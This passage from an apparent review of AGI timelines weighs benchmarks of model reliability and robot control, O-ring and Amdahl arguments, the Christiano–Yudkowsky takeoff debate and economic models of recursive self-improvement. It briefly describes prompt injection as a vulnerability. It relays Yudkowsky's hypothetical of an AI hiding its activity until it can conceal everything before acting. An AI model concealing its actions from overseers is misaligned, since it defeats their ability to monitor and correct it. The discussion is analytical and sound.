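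Kelly and colleagues measured this by having each model answer every question six times. If *c* of the six answers are correct, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all correct is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Five correct answers give 5/15, or one third. A family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions, which is the chance that all sixteen picked answers are correct. One mistake in a family's 24 answers cuts its score from 100 to 33 percent.

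The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 percent on the stricter measure. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent. If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would get sixteen in a row right only 61 percent of the time. The actual scores are higher because errors are concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

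A model that failed one question in a family testing the same skill was only slightly more likely to fail the others. Among the twelve best models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any mistake had just one question wrong. The models therefore usually have the skill but don't apply it every time. Sometimes they answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose crucial detail has been changed. This accounted for 8 percent of wrong answers.

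People are unreliable too. Human testers answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-try scores. Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone to answer the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure for sixteen correct answers in a row, but it would surely be below 90.8 percent. This makes it hard to argue that AGI requires perfect consistency. People do have an advantage, because their employers know roughly what kinds of mistake to expect and have built procedures around them.

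Some kinds of unreliability may come from training models to predict text. A model trained this way learns to take cues from whatever it is reading. That makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page and the model follows them. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this vulnerability may be unavoidable in good predictors trained on varied text. They also suspect that models invent facts partly because their training data does not show how uncertain each statement is. Newer models have improved on both problems, but Genewein and colleagues can't say whether the improvement will continue.

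### Physical action

A system needs a body to count as HLMI, which includes every task, but not to count as AGI if the definition covers only cognitive work. Internet text contains little about how hard to grip an egg, and a language model usually controls a robot by writing code, which is slow.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands for ten tasks, including playing a melody on a toy piano, pouring coffee and loading a dishwasher. Each model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task ten times in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and the next best model, Claude Fable 5.2, in 43.

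The average hides sharp differences between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect on the piano, on an abacus and at fitting parts onto a cart. But in 90 attempts across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

Progress on real robots is also fast. The robotics company XDOF tests models on a two-armed robot with 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, the success rate rose from 19.6 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, two things no AI had managed in this test before.

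Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark that uses real robots. Each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Playground, which ranks robot-control systems, calculates that the share would reach nine in ten within a year at the pace of the last three months, but only about a quarter at the pace of the last two years. The gap between these estimates shows how little anyone can conclude from three months of data.

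A single model may not have to do everything. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a separate controller that can already move the robot. If that arrangement is good enough, physical action requires two systems that work well together rather than a new kind of language model.

### Gaps of scale and gaps of design

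A gap is one of scale if it shrinks when developers apply more compute or data to the same basic design. Kelly and colleagues tested one form of added compute by changing how long models reasoned. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42.4 points on mathematics and algorithms but by only 3.1 points on vision. Longer reasoning therefore makes answers to symbolic problems much more reliable but barely improves perception.

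New models are improving at perception. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9 percent for consistency on vision in the same test, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months later, scored 90.2 percent. The vision part has only 51 families of questions, so both figures are uncertain by about ten points. Outsiders can't tell whether the gain came from more pictures, more computation or a change in design, but closing this gap does not seem to require decades of research.

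Missing training data is easily mistaken for a missing component. The designer of a set of tests for humanoid robots, interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, assumed that a robot would need a sense of touch to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using cameras alone, after training on more video demonstrations. The designer admitted he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible.

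Continual learning is the clearest case of a design gap, because making a model larger does not allow its weights to change after training. Developers can partly compensate by releasing new models often and training each one on what people learned from using the last. Every copy would then learn the same general lessons, but no copy would come to know a particular workplace the way a longtime employee does. Customers may also refuse to let a developer train on their private records.

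The evidence supports counting continual learning among the unsolved problems in premise 1, though systems that keep good enough notes might not need it for many jobs. The case for including perception and resistance to hidden instructions is weaker. Current systems are also unreliable and plan poorly, but both problems have shrunk so quickly under the current approach that they seem more likely to need further work than a new invention.

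### The record of fallen obstacles

*But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* argues that researchers will probably overcome whatever obstacles remain, because they have overcome earlier ones. For decades, programs could hardly tell a picture of a cat from one of a car, until the network AlexNet made a large advance in 2012. Computers still struggled with Go after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but AlphaGo beat a leading Go player in 2016. In 2019 language models had trouble staying coherent, and a year later GPT-3 could write passable news articles. Private investment in AI was also more than twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2012, and there were about six times as many research teams.

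Events in 2026 strengthen this argument. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 percent to nearly 100 percent within the year, and Pokémon, which the essay gave as an example of a remaining weakness, stopped being one about as quickly.

*AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from late 2024, argues that AI is advancing fast but still has a long way to go. Researchers tend to test what is easy to test, such as passing a bar exam, rather than what is hard to test, such as practising law. The essay imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming. It seems about to win everything until people notice that it has never faced an opponent or played in a team. Similarly, some of AI's weaknesses may become visible only after it has overcome its present ones.

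The same essay points out that scaling did not overcome every earlier obstacle. OpenAI's o1, the company's first model to sustain long chains of reasoning, needed a new training method, and AlexNet and AlphaGo needed new designs. This record shows that researchers keep finding the ideas they need, which is consistent with premise 1 but counts against premise 2, at least if "long research" means decades. It can't show that the next idea will come as quickly, and people who compile such records tend to remember the obstacles that researchers overcame.

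Sceptics could keep naming new obstacles, and companies could keep choosing the tests that suit them. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Choosing the tasks in advance is one fairer way to settle the matter. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage did this with a list of ten very different tasks, and specified that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

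## Whether many obstacles make arrival gradual

Mathematicians looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years before one appeared in 2026. They proved many partial results in that time, but nobody could use those in place of the full theorem. Because a long search can end in a sudden find, the argument needs premise 3, which is a claim about how separate abilities combine.

### Averages and products

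Suppose AGI needs ten abilities, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (as good as a capable person), and overall capability is the average of the ten scores. If researchers develop the abilities at different times, overall capability rises in steps of at most 0.1. The more abilities AGI needs, the smaller these steps are.

Capability might instead be the product of the ten. Suppose nine abilities are at 0.99 and the last one rises from 0.1 to 0.9:

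0.99⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.09

0.99⁹ × 0.9 ≈ 0.82

The average rises only from 0.90 to 0.98 with the same change. A product can also rise steeply when no ability jumps. In this example all ten improve together by 0.05 a year:

| Year | Each ability | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

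Almost nine tenths of the gain comes in the last four years.

Economists call the multiplying case an O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* credits the idea to Michael Kremer and explains that one weak link lowers the value of the whole effort. Most real work lies between the two models. A travel agent who knows the hotels can make up for writing clumsy emails, but a surgeon's skill can't make up for operating on the wrong knee.

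AI has already behaved somewhat like the product model. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI corrected how the test software handled the model's memory. Its weights hadn't changed, so it already had the other abilities it needed.

### The last part of a job

If AI does a share *p* of a job instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Automating 50 percent of the job doubles the speed, automating 90 percent makes it 10 times as fast, and 99 percent makes it 100 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists have used since 1967 to work out the benefit of adding processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to work done with AI, where whatever is new about the task limits the speed.

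Early automation therefore looks disappointing. Making 2 percent of a job instantaneous speeds up the whole job by only 2 percent, while raising that share from 98 to 99 percent doubles the speed. If AI took over ten more percentage points of a job every year, starting from 50 percent, the job would run 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10 times as fast as it did before automation. A year later, humans would do none of the work, and only the machine's speed would limit it.

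The end is much less abrupt if the last parts are the hardest. If the human share halves every year instead of falling by ten points, the speed doubles every year, and no year stands out. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes reliability this way, as a "march of nines" in which going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes about as much work as going from 90 to 99. Self-driving cars are an example. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list predictions of their arrival going back to 1940, most of them far too early, and attribute the errors to the many rare situations that cars must handle.

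Something similar applies to the whole economy. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, conclude from American data that such links restrain a growth explosion. By contrast, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Even if the large gains are delayed until nearly every weak link has gone, they could then come close together rather than gradually.

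### People who fill the gaps

The product example assumed that the AI works alone. If a person supplies the missing ability at 0.9, the person and the AI together already score 0.82 before the AI acquires it. Solving the last obstacle then leaves the quality of the work unchanged, so the quality of what the employer sells never jumps from 0.09 to 0.82.

According to the argument from uneven skills, a machine can replace a person completely only when it is good enough at everything the job requires, and by the time its weakest skill is adequate, others may be far beyond human level. For example, a car that can drive safely everywhere might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might jump when such cars became common. AI Impacts answers that this should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, yet large jumps are uncommon. People can usually use a machine's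 strengths before it can replace them, as drivers did with satellite navigation.

People who work with an AI system don't gain its speed. AI Impacts concedes that a computer's fast reactions don't help a human driver who still has to steer. The same limit applies to office work when a person must approve every step. Someone who works 40 hours a week is present for less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so removing the need for approval could more than quadruple output even if each step took as long as before. The employer could also run many more copies of the system. Human help therefore does more to reduce the jump in what AI can accomplish than the jump in how much work it gets done.

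Employers may also automate suddenly even if the technology improves smoothly. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, whose qualities multiply to determine output. If a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time to do the others well, so partial automation can raise workers' income. But automating one task may not be worthwhile unless the firm also automates several others, so the firm may automate them all at once.

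Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a related result for jobs made up of successive steps. In their model, better AI can bring disproportionate gains when it carries out several steps in a row. Consistent with this, their data show that the steps AI performs tend to be adjacent, and that jobs use AI less when the steps suited to it are scattered.

### Christiano's slightly worse AI

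In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues for a gradual arrival without relying on the averaging model. He observes that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make, so someone will probably make it earlier. He then claims that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, with almost as much effect on growth and military power. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker ones had already changed.

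Christiano argues that competition for profit makes a gradual arrival more likely. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a less capable AI that would still transform the world, and made enormous profits in those six months. He also expects designers to accept higher costs or lower speed to get a property as valuable as generality, so it would appear early and in a weak form.

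AI Impacts illustrates the economic argument with hypothetical guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not jump with it, because the better gun would also cost far more. This argument holds only if manufacturers know where the threshold is. AI developers may not know which missing ability is holding everything else back, or how much it would be worth.

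Christiano is not certain of his conclusion. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule and the difference between chimpanzees and humans the best counterargument. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published Yudkowsky's point-by-point reply and a debate between the two. Yudkowsky accepts that a weaker predecessor will exist but denies that it must have much effect. He argues that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 percent of the ability, and that one with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the impact. For example, no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes,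 but not ones that flew 80 percent slower.

Some of the thresholds lie outside the AI. A system that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes most of the time. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow institutions to limit weaker AI's effect on the economy, so world output could stay on trend until a system appears that can get around them.

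He also uses the example of nuclear piles, an early form of reactor, which can behave completely differently even when they are nearly identical. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. After *n* generations, one neutron has become *k*ⁿ neutrons. After 10,000 generations, this is about 0.00005 neutrons if *k* = 0.999 and about 22,000 if *k* = 1.001.

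A nuclear chain reaction gives more warning than Yudkowsky's use of the example suggests. Below the threshold, one neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The same formula applies to automation. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago measured this growth as they added layers to the first pile in 1942, and predicted when the reaction would sustain itself. So people can predict an abrupt change if they measure the right quantity.

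Events since the debate favour Christiano on whether weaker versions are useful. The steep rise in AI agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index shows that AI has become valuable well before it does most human work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributes it to reasoning models. Christiano's view allows for a new ingredient to steepen the trend in this way, and Epoch AI explained the data without a single great leap.

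This evidence is consistent with Yudkowsky's position, because he allowed that weaker systems might make a lot of money for a while. The rise on the Remote Labor Index also took only about a year. But the evidence does count against a version of the product model in which AI stays nearly worthless until the last ability is in place.

### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, accepts that AGI requires an idea nobody has had yet. He guesses that it is 5 to 25 years away, but still expects a very sudden arrival. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and will never acquire through more training.

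His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He describes it as more or less one learning algorithm running in about 100 million similar units, with a design simple enough to fit in the genome. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with this same design, unmodified. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a simulation that does what it does.

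Byrnes thinks very little work separates the first impressive system of this kind from one far beyond human ability. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years of research and no more than about two calendar years, even if AI does not help improve itself. A single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a system to human level. The new approach would look unimpressive until nearly the end, because people would notice it only when it did something language models could not. By then, he argues, its developers would have almost everything they needed. If they got stuck, they could turn to what he calls a "neuroscience overhang", some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

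Byrnes also challenges people who expect gradual progress. They argue that any easy source of improvement will be used up early, so something else must determine the rate of progress. He replies that they can't say this about every ingredient, because something specific has to be slow, and he does not see what it would be.

Inefficiency is one obstacle that could make arrival gradual, because the first working version of a new algorithm usually wastes a lot of computation. A cluster of 25,000 H100 chips does roughly 250,000 times as many operations per second as a good gaming card. If artificial general intelligence can eventually be trained on the card, a version of the algorithm that is 250,000 times less efficient should already work on the cluster. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of current methods triples each year. At that rate, getting from the cluster to the card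 would take more than eleven years. Even at tenfold a year it would take more than five, and developers would have useful systems throughout.

Byrnes expects researchers to make these savings early, while nobody is paying attention. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) he adds that language models have had a long series of efficiency gains because they depend on data and compute, so a brain-like system would not have a similar series. He may be right, but he is assuming a good deal about an algorithm nobody has seen.

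The brain's history also gives some reason to doubt an all-or-nothing algorithm. Evolution keeps changes that help at the time, so the cortex probably came from many useful improvements. Engineers might find these one by one, but not necessarily in the same order. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though its inventors had a working engine at each stage.

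AI Impacts objects that people have invented many simple things and that few of them caused large jumps. To be persuaded, it would need a strong reason to think intelligence is simpler than other inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the possible profits are large. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, both simple ideas that people could have had much earlier.

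In 2026, language models proved theorems that no person had been able to prove, which weakens another part of Byrnes's case. He thought that these models learn mainly by imitating human text, which would limit them to existing human knowledge, and he expected them to remain ordinary research tools. His algorithm may still exist, but a jump is now less likely because a new method would have to surpass much stronger systems, and developers could combine it with them.

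### Overhang

Byrnes's scenario depends on a very large hardware overhang, meaning that the world already has far more chips than his algorithm would need. Abilities can also form an overhang. In the product example, nine abilities at 0.99 are almost useless until the tenth improves, and then all nine become valuable together.

The common picture of algorithmic progress as a long series of small improvements may be misleading, because the benefits of some ideas grow with scale. By an earlier estimate, algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports tests of key innovations from that period on small models, which could account for less than a tenfold gain. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the estimated gain to innovations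 that help more as compute increases.

How suddenly such an idea takes effect depends on when researchers find it. Suppose an idea makes training twice as efficient at 10²⁰ operations, and this factor doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁶ operations, the idea makes training 128 times as efficient. Researchers who had the idea from the beginning would get that gain gradually over many years as their compute grew, while those who found it only after reaching 10²⁶ would get it all at once.

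Continual learning could release an overhang of this sort. Companies already use capable models in many workplaces, and if those models could suddenly retain what they learned there, they could all start gaining experience at once. Written notes and frequent new releases already provide part of this benefit, though, and each partial solution reduces how much a complete one would add.

### Multiplying the odds

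People who stress the number of obstacles sometimes multiply their probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached 0.4 percent for transformative AGI by 2043 in this way:

| Condition | Their estimate | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | Still open |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% | Partly met, on short tasks |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | Main assumption looks wrong |
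| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Still open |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | Open, but tied to running cost |
| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90%, 95% | Still open |

An AI could be as intelligent as a person, write well-cited scientific papers and advise governments, and still not meet their standard if it were expensive to run. They expected "stunning advancements" before 2043 and thought transformative AGI rather likely by 2100, so their estimate is not evidence against AGI in the ordinary sense.

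Multiplying the conditions' probabilities gives the correct joint chance if each probability assumes that all the earlier conditions have come true. The result is badly wrong if the conditions share causes and the forecaster ignores this. Ten conditions with a 60 percent chance each have a joint chance of 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent, if they are independent, but 60 percent if either all of them come true or none do.

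Partial correlation between the conditions can also greatly raise the chance of meeting them all. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of ten conditions has a 90 percent chance of being met if it is easy and a 30 percent chance if it is hard. Each condition then has a 60 percent chance on its own, but the chance of meeting all ten is about 17 percent, compared with 0.6 percent if the conditions were independent. Meeting the first condition makes it more likely that AGI is easy, which raises the chance of meeting the second to 75 percent. If the first nine are met, the chance of meeting the tenth is close to 90 percent.

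Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they say they made each estimate conditional on the earlier ones. For example, they assumed that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories much faster than at present, but would also run a higher risk of war. Even so, 46 percent for chips and power looks low for a conditional estimate, because AGI that costs less than $25 an hour to run probably needs little computation, and therefore fewer chips.

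Events have undermined the cost estimate most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would need computing power within a factor of 10,000 of their very high figure for the brain, which means at least about 10¹⁶ operations per second. A language model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 100 tokens per second, that is 2 × 10¹³ operations per second, or 500 times less than the bottom of their range. Such models are not yet AGI, and hard tasks can require many copies or long reasoning, but the models already do much of the work that people once thought would need a machine as powerful as the brain.

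Costs are also falling faster than better hardware alone would allow. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Running costs may not fall as quickly as training costs, so this is only indirect evidence about the price of an AGI worker.

The estimate for learning is also partly out of date, since GPT-6 Astra learned the small ARC-AGI-3 games faster than the typical person, though it did not learn them permanently. If the estimates for learning and cost both rise to 80 percent, the overall probability becomes 4 percent. If AGI is defined by cognitive work alone, the estimate for robots can be dropped, and the probability rises to nearly 7 percent. Raising the estimate for chips and power to 80 percent as well brings it to about 12 percent. The judges of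 the contest Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered had put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between 10 and 45 percent.

None of these figures measures how suddenly AGI would arrive. If anything, a strict list of necessary conditions favours a sudden arrival. If nothing transformative happens until every condition is met, AGI's effects would look abrupt once the last one is. Multiplying the conditions' probabilities, which makes AGI look unlikely by a given date, relies on the same requirement that all of them be met.

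### When the inference holds

In the product model, the proportional growth of capability over a short period is the sum of the proportional growth of each ability. If nine abilities stay fixed and the last rises ninefold over five years, capability grows by about 55 percent a year. If the last one rises ninefold in a month, so does capability. The number of obstacles does not change this, because when ninety-nine abilities are finished, a ninefold rise in the hundredth still raises capability ninefold.

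Long research therefore implies a gradual technical arrival if the abilities can largely make up for one another, or if those that can't do so improve in small steps. Perception and reliability have mostly improved in small steps so far. Continual learning might not, since nobody knows whether its partial solutions will keep getting better or whether one method will suddenly replace them. The economic effects will also be gradual only if people can fill the remaining gaps without slowing the machines to human speed, and if there is no large overhang for the final advance to release.

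For arrival to be gradual, the obstacles must also be overcome at different times. This has happened in the past, partly because human researchers are scarce and specialise in different problems. But AI systems able to do the research could work on all the remaining obstacles at once.

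## Whether AI can remove the obstacles itself

Premise 2 holds that each unsolved problem requires long research, and its defenders usually have human researchers in mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. At a hundred times the speed, a problem that would take people thirty years would take less than four months. This seriously challenges the argument from obstacles because the dispute is only over how long the obstacles take to remove, not whether they are real.

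The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, but they estimate that the cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work. AI's faster growth adds little to the total as long as its share is tiny. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that people do 100 units of research a year and AI does 1, and that human research grows by 5 percent a year and AI research tenfold. Total research then grows by 14 percent in the first year, 83 percent in the second, and more than fivefold in the third.

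MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in subjects that depend mainly on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. AI research shares features with both groups. Much of it is writing code, but researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it.

### Why a feedback loop can fade

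Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from AI: removing duplicate text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Researchers can make each of these gains only once. Economists have likewise found that steady progress takes more and more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

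Recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, therefore has to outrun the growing difficulty of that research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would. They ask whether progress would keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computers, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Their basic condition is

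*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

All three quantities are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 percent change in another:

- *a* is the effect of existing algorithms on the amount of improvement researchers make each year, leaving aside any help from AI. It is below 1 if ideas get harder to find quickly enough.
- *b* is the effect of AI's capability on that yearly improvement.
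- *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capability.

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a proportion. If algorithms get 10 percent better and the next year's improvement is 10 percent larger, the growth rate stays the same. If the next improvement is only 8 percent larger, the growth rate falls, even though AI is still helping.

With the invented values *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the acceleration fades. If AI becomes more useful in research and *b* rises to 0.9, the total is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12, and progress keeps speeding up.

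A total slightly above 1 does not compress decades into months, however. Suppose algorithms start out improving threefold a year, and call the total *s*. With *s* constant and no growth in outside inputs, the number of years until algorithms are a thousand times as efficient is

(1000^(1 − *s*) − 1) / ((1 − *s*) ln 3)

| Total feedback, *s* | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.6 years |
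| 1 (steady growth) | 6.3 years |
| 1.12 | 4.3 years |
| 1.5 | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 11 months |

Raising the feedback strength from 0.8 to 1.12 cuts about nine years from the time needed for a thousandfold gain, but the gain still takes more than four years. For it to happen within months, the feedback would have to be about twice as strong as the threshold requires.

If the total stays constant at any value above 1, the same equation makes efficiency infinite at a definite date, about seven and a half years away for a total of 1.12. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and point out that frictions in real, finite systems normally slow growth long before then, so the curve becomes S-shaped. Nobody knows where the curve would flatten for AI research, and it could be far above the human level.

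### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In the past, multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 has added 6.5 points to a model's score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both tripled each year, so efficiency grows in proportion to research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, a 6.5-point gain must therefore multiply research effort by about 2.7, which means each point must raise research productivity by roughly 15 percent.

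The observed figure is about 9 percent a point, or a fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. Meeting the condition would have required an almost twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

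Self-reports of this kind are weak evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report (METR 2026). It also noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point.

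But the estimate could also be too low for the present, because it is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 17 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The 15 percent threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. At that rate, with the same growth in research inputs, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs have grown faster than Cunningham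 and colleagues assumed, each unit of input has produced less progress, and the threshold is higher than 15 percent. Their calculation is good evidence that the loop was not far above the threshold in the recent past, but it can't establish whether the loop is above it now.

### Spurts and narrow acceleration

AI helps with some parts of AI research more than others, so it could produce a burst of progress that stops once the easy improvements have been made. If the code that runs a model on its chips already reaches half the possible speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, progress also slows once the parts of training that AI can't improve take up most of the training time.

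Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI might improve rapidly at optimising programs and proving theorems but only at an ordinary pace at running a school. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

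Whether AI can remove the obstacles in premise 1 depends largely on whether progress on narrow tasks carries over to other problems. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, for example, that an AI system used only to raise benchmark scores might discover a method that learns from very few examples and updates a model's weights during use. That would solve continual learning, the clearest design gap in current models, even though the system that found the method was narrow.

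### More kinds of work and more workers

A model that measures AI's research ability with a single number assumes that quantity can replace quality. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

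In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but progress is still limited by how fast people do theirs. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks but has to run them all on the same chips.

Tadepalli estimates each condition from recent trends, and each estimate has to exceed 1:

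- For efficiency, the research AI can do per unit of compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, the ratio is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.
- For capability, he uses the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. This has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. If people did half of the work, three doublings would leave them with about 3 percent. After removing the part of the trend that came from extra compute, his estimate for this condition is 3.45.

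Both estimates exceed 1, but their 95 percent intervals are wide, running from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published estimates. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws.

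His central estimate of 1.07 for efficiency also implies much slower acceleration than the word "explosion" suggests. At that value, a tenfold increase in all the research ever done would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 17 percent. A very fast loop would need efficiency to improve much faster than in his central estimate.

### Researchers without enough computers

Tadepalli leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. If a million AI researchers all have to wait for the same cluster, most of them add little. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this is by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers, or how easily one can replace the other.

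The following table shows what different values would mean if a company had a hundred times as many researchers but no more compute. It assumes that researchers and compute carry equal weight in the formula Whitfill and Wu use.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times the researchers | Limit with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | None |
| 1 | 10 times | None |
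| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

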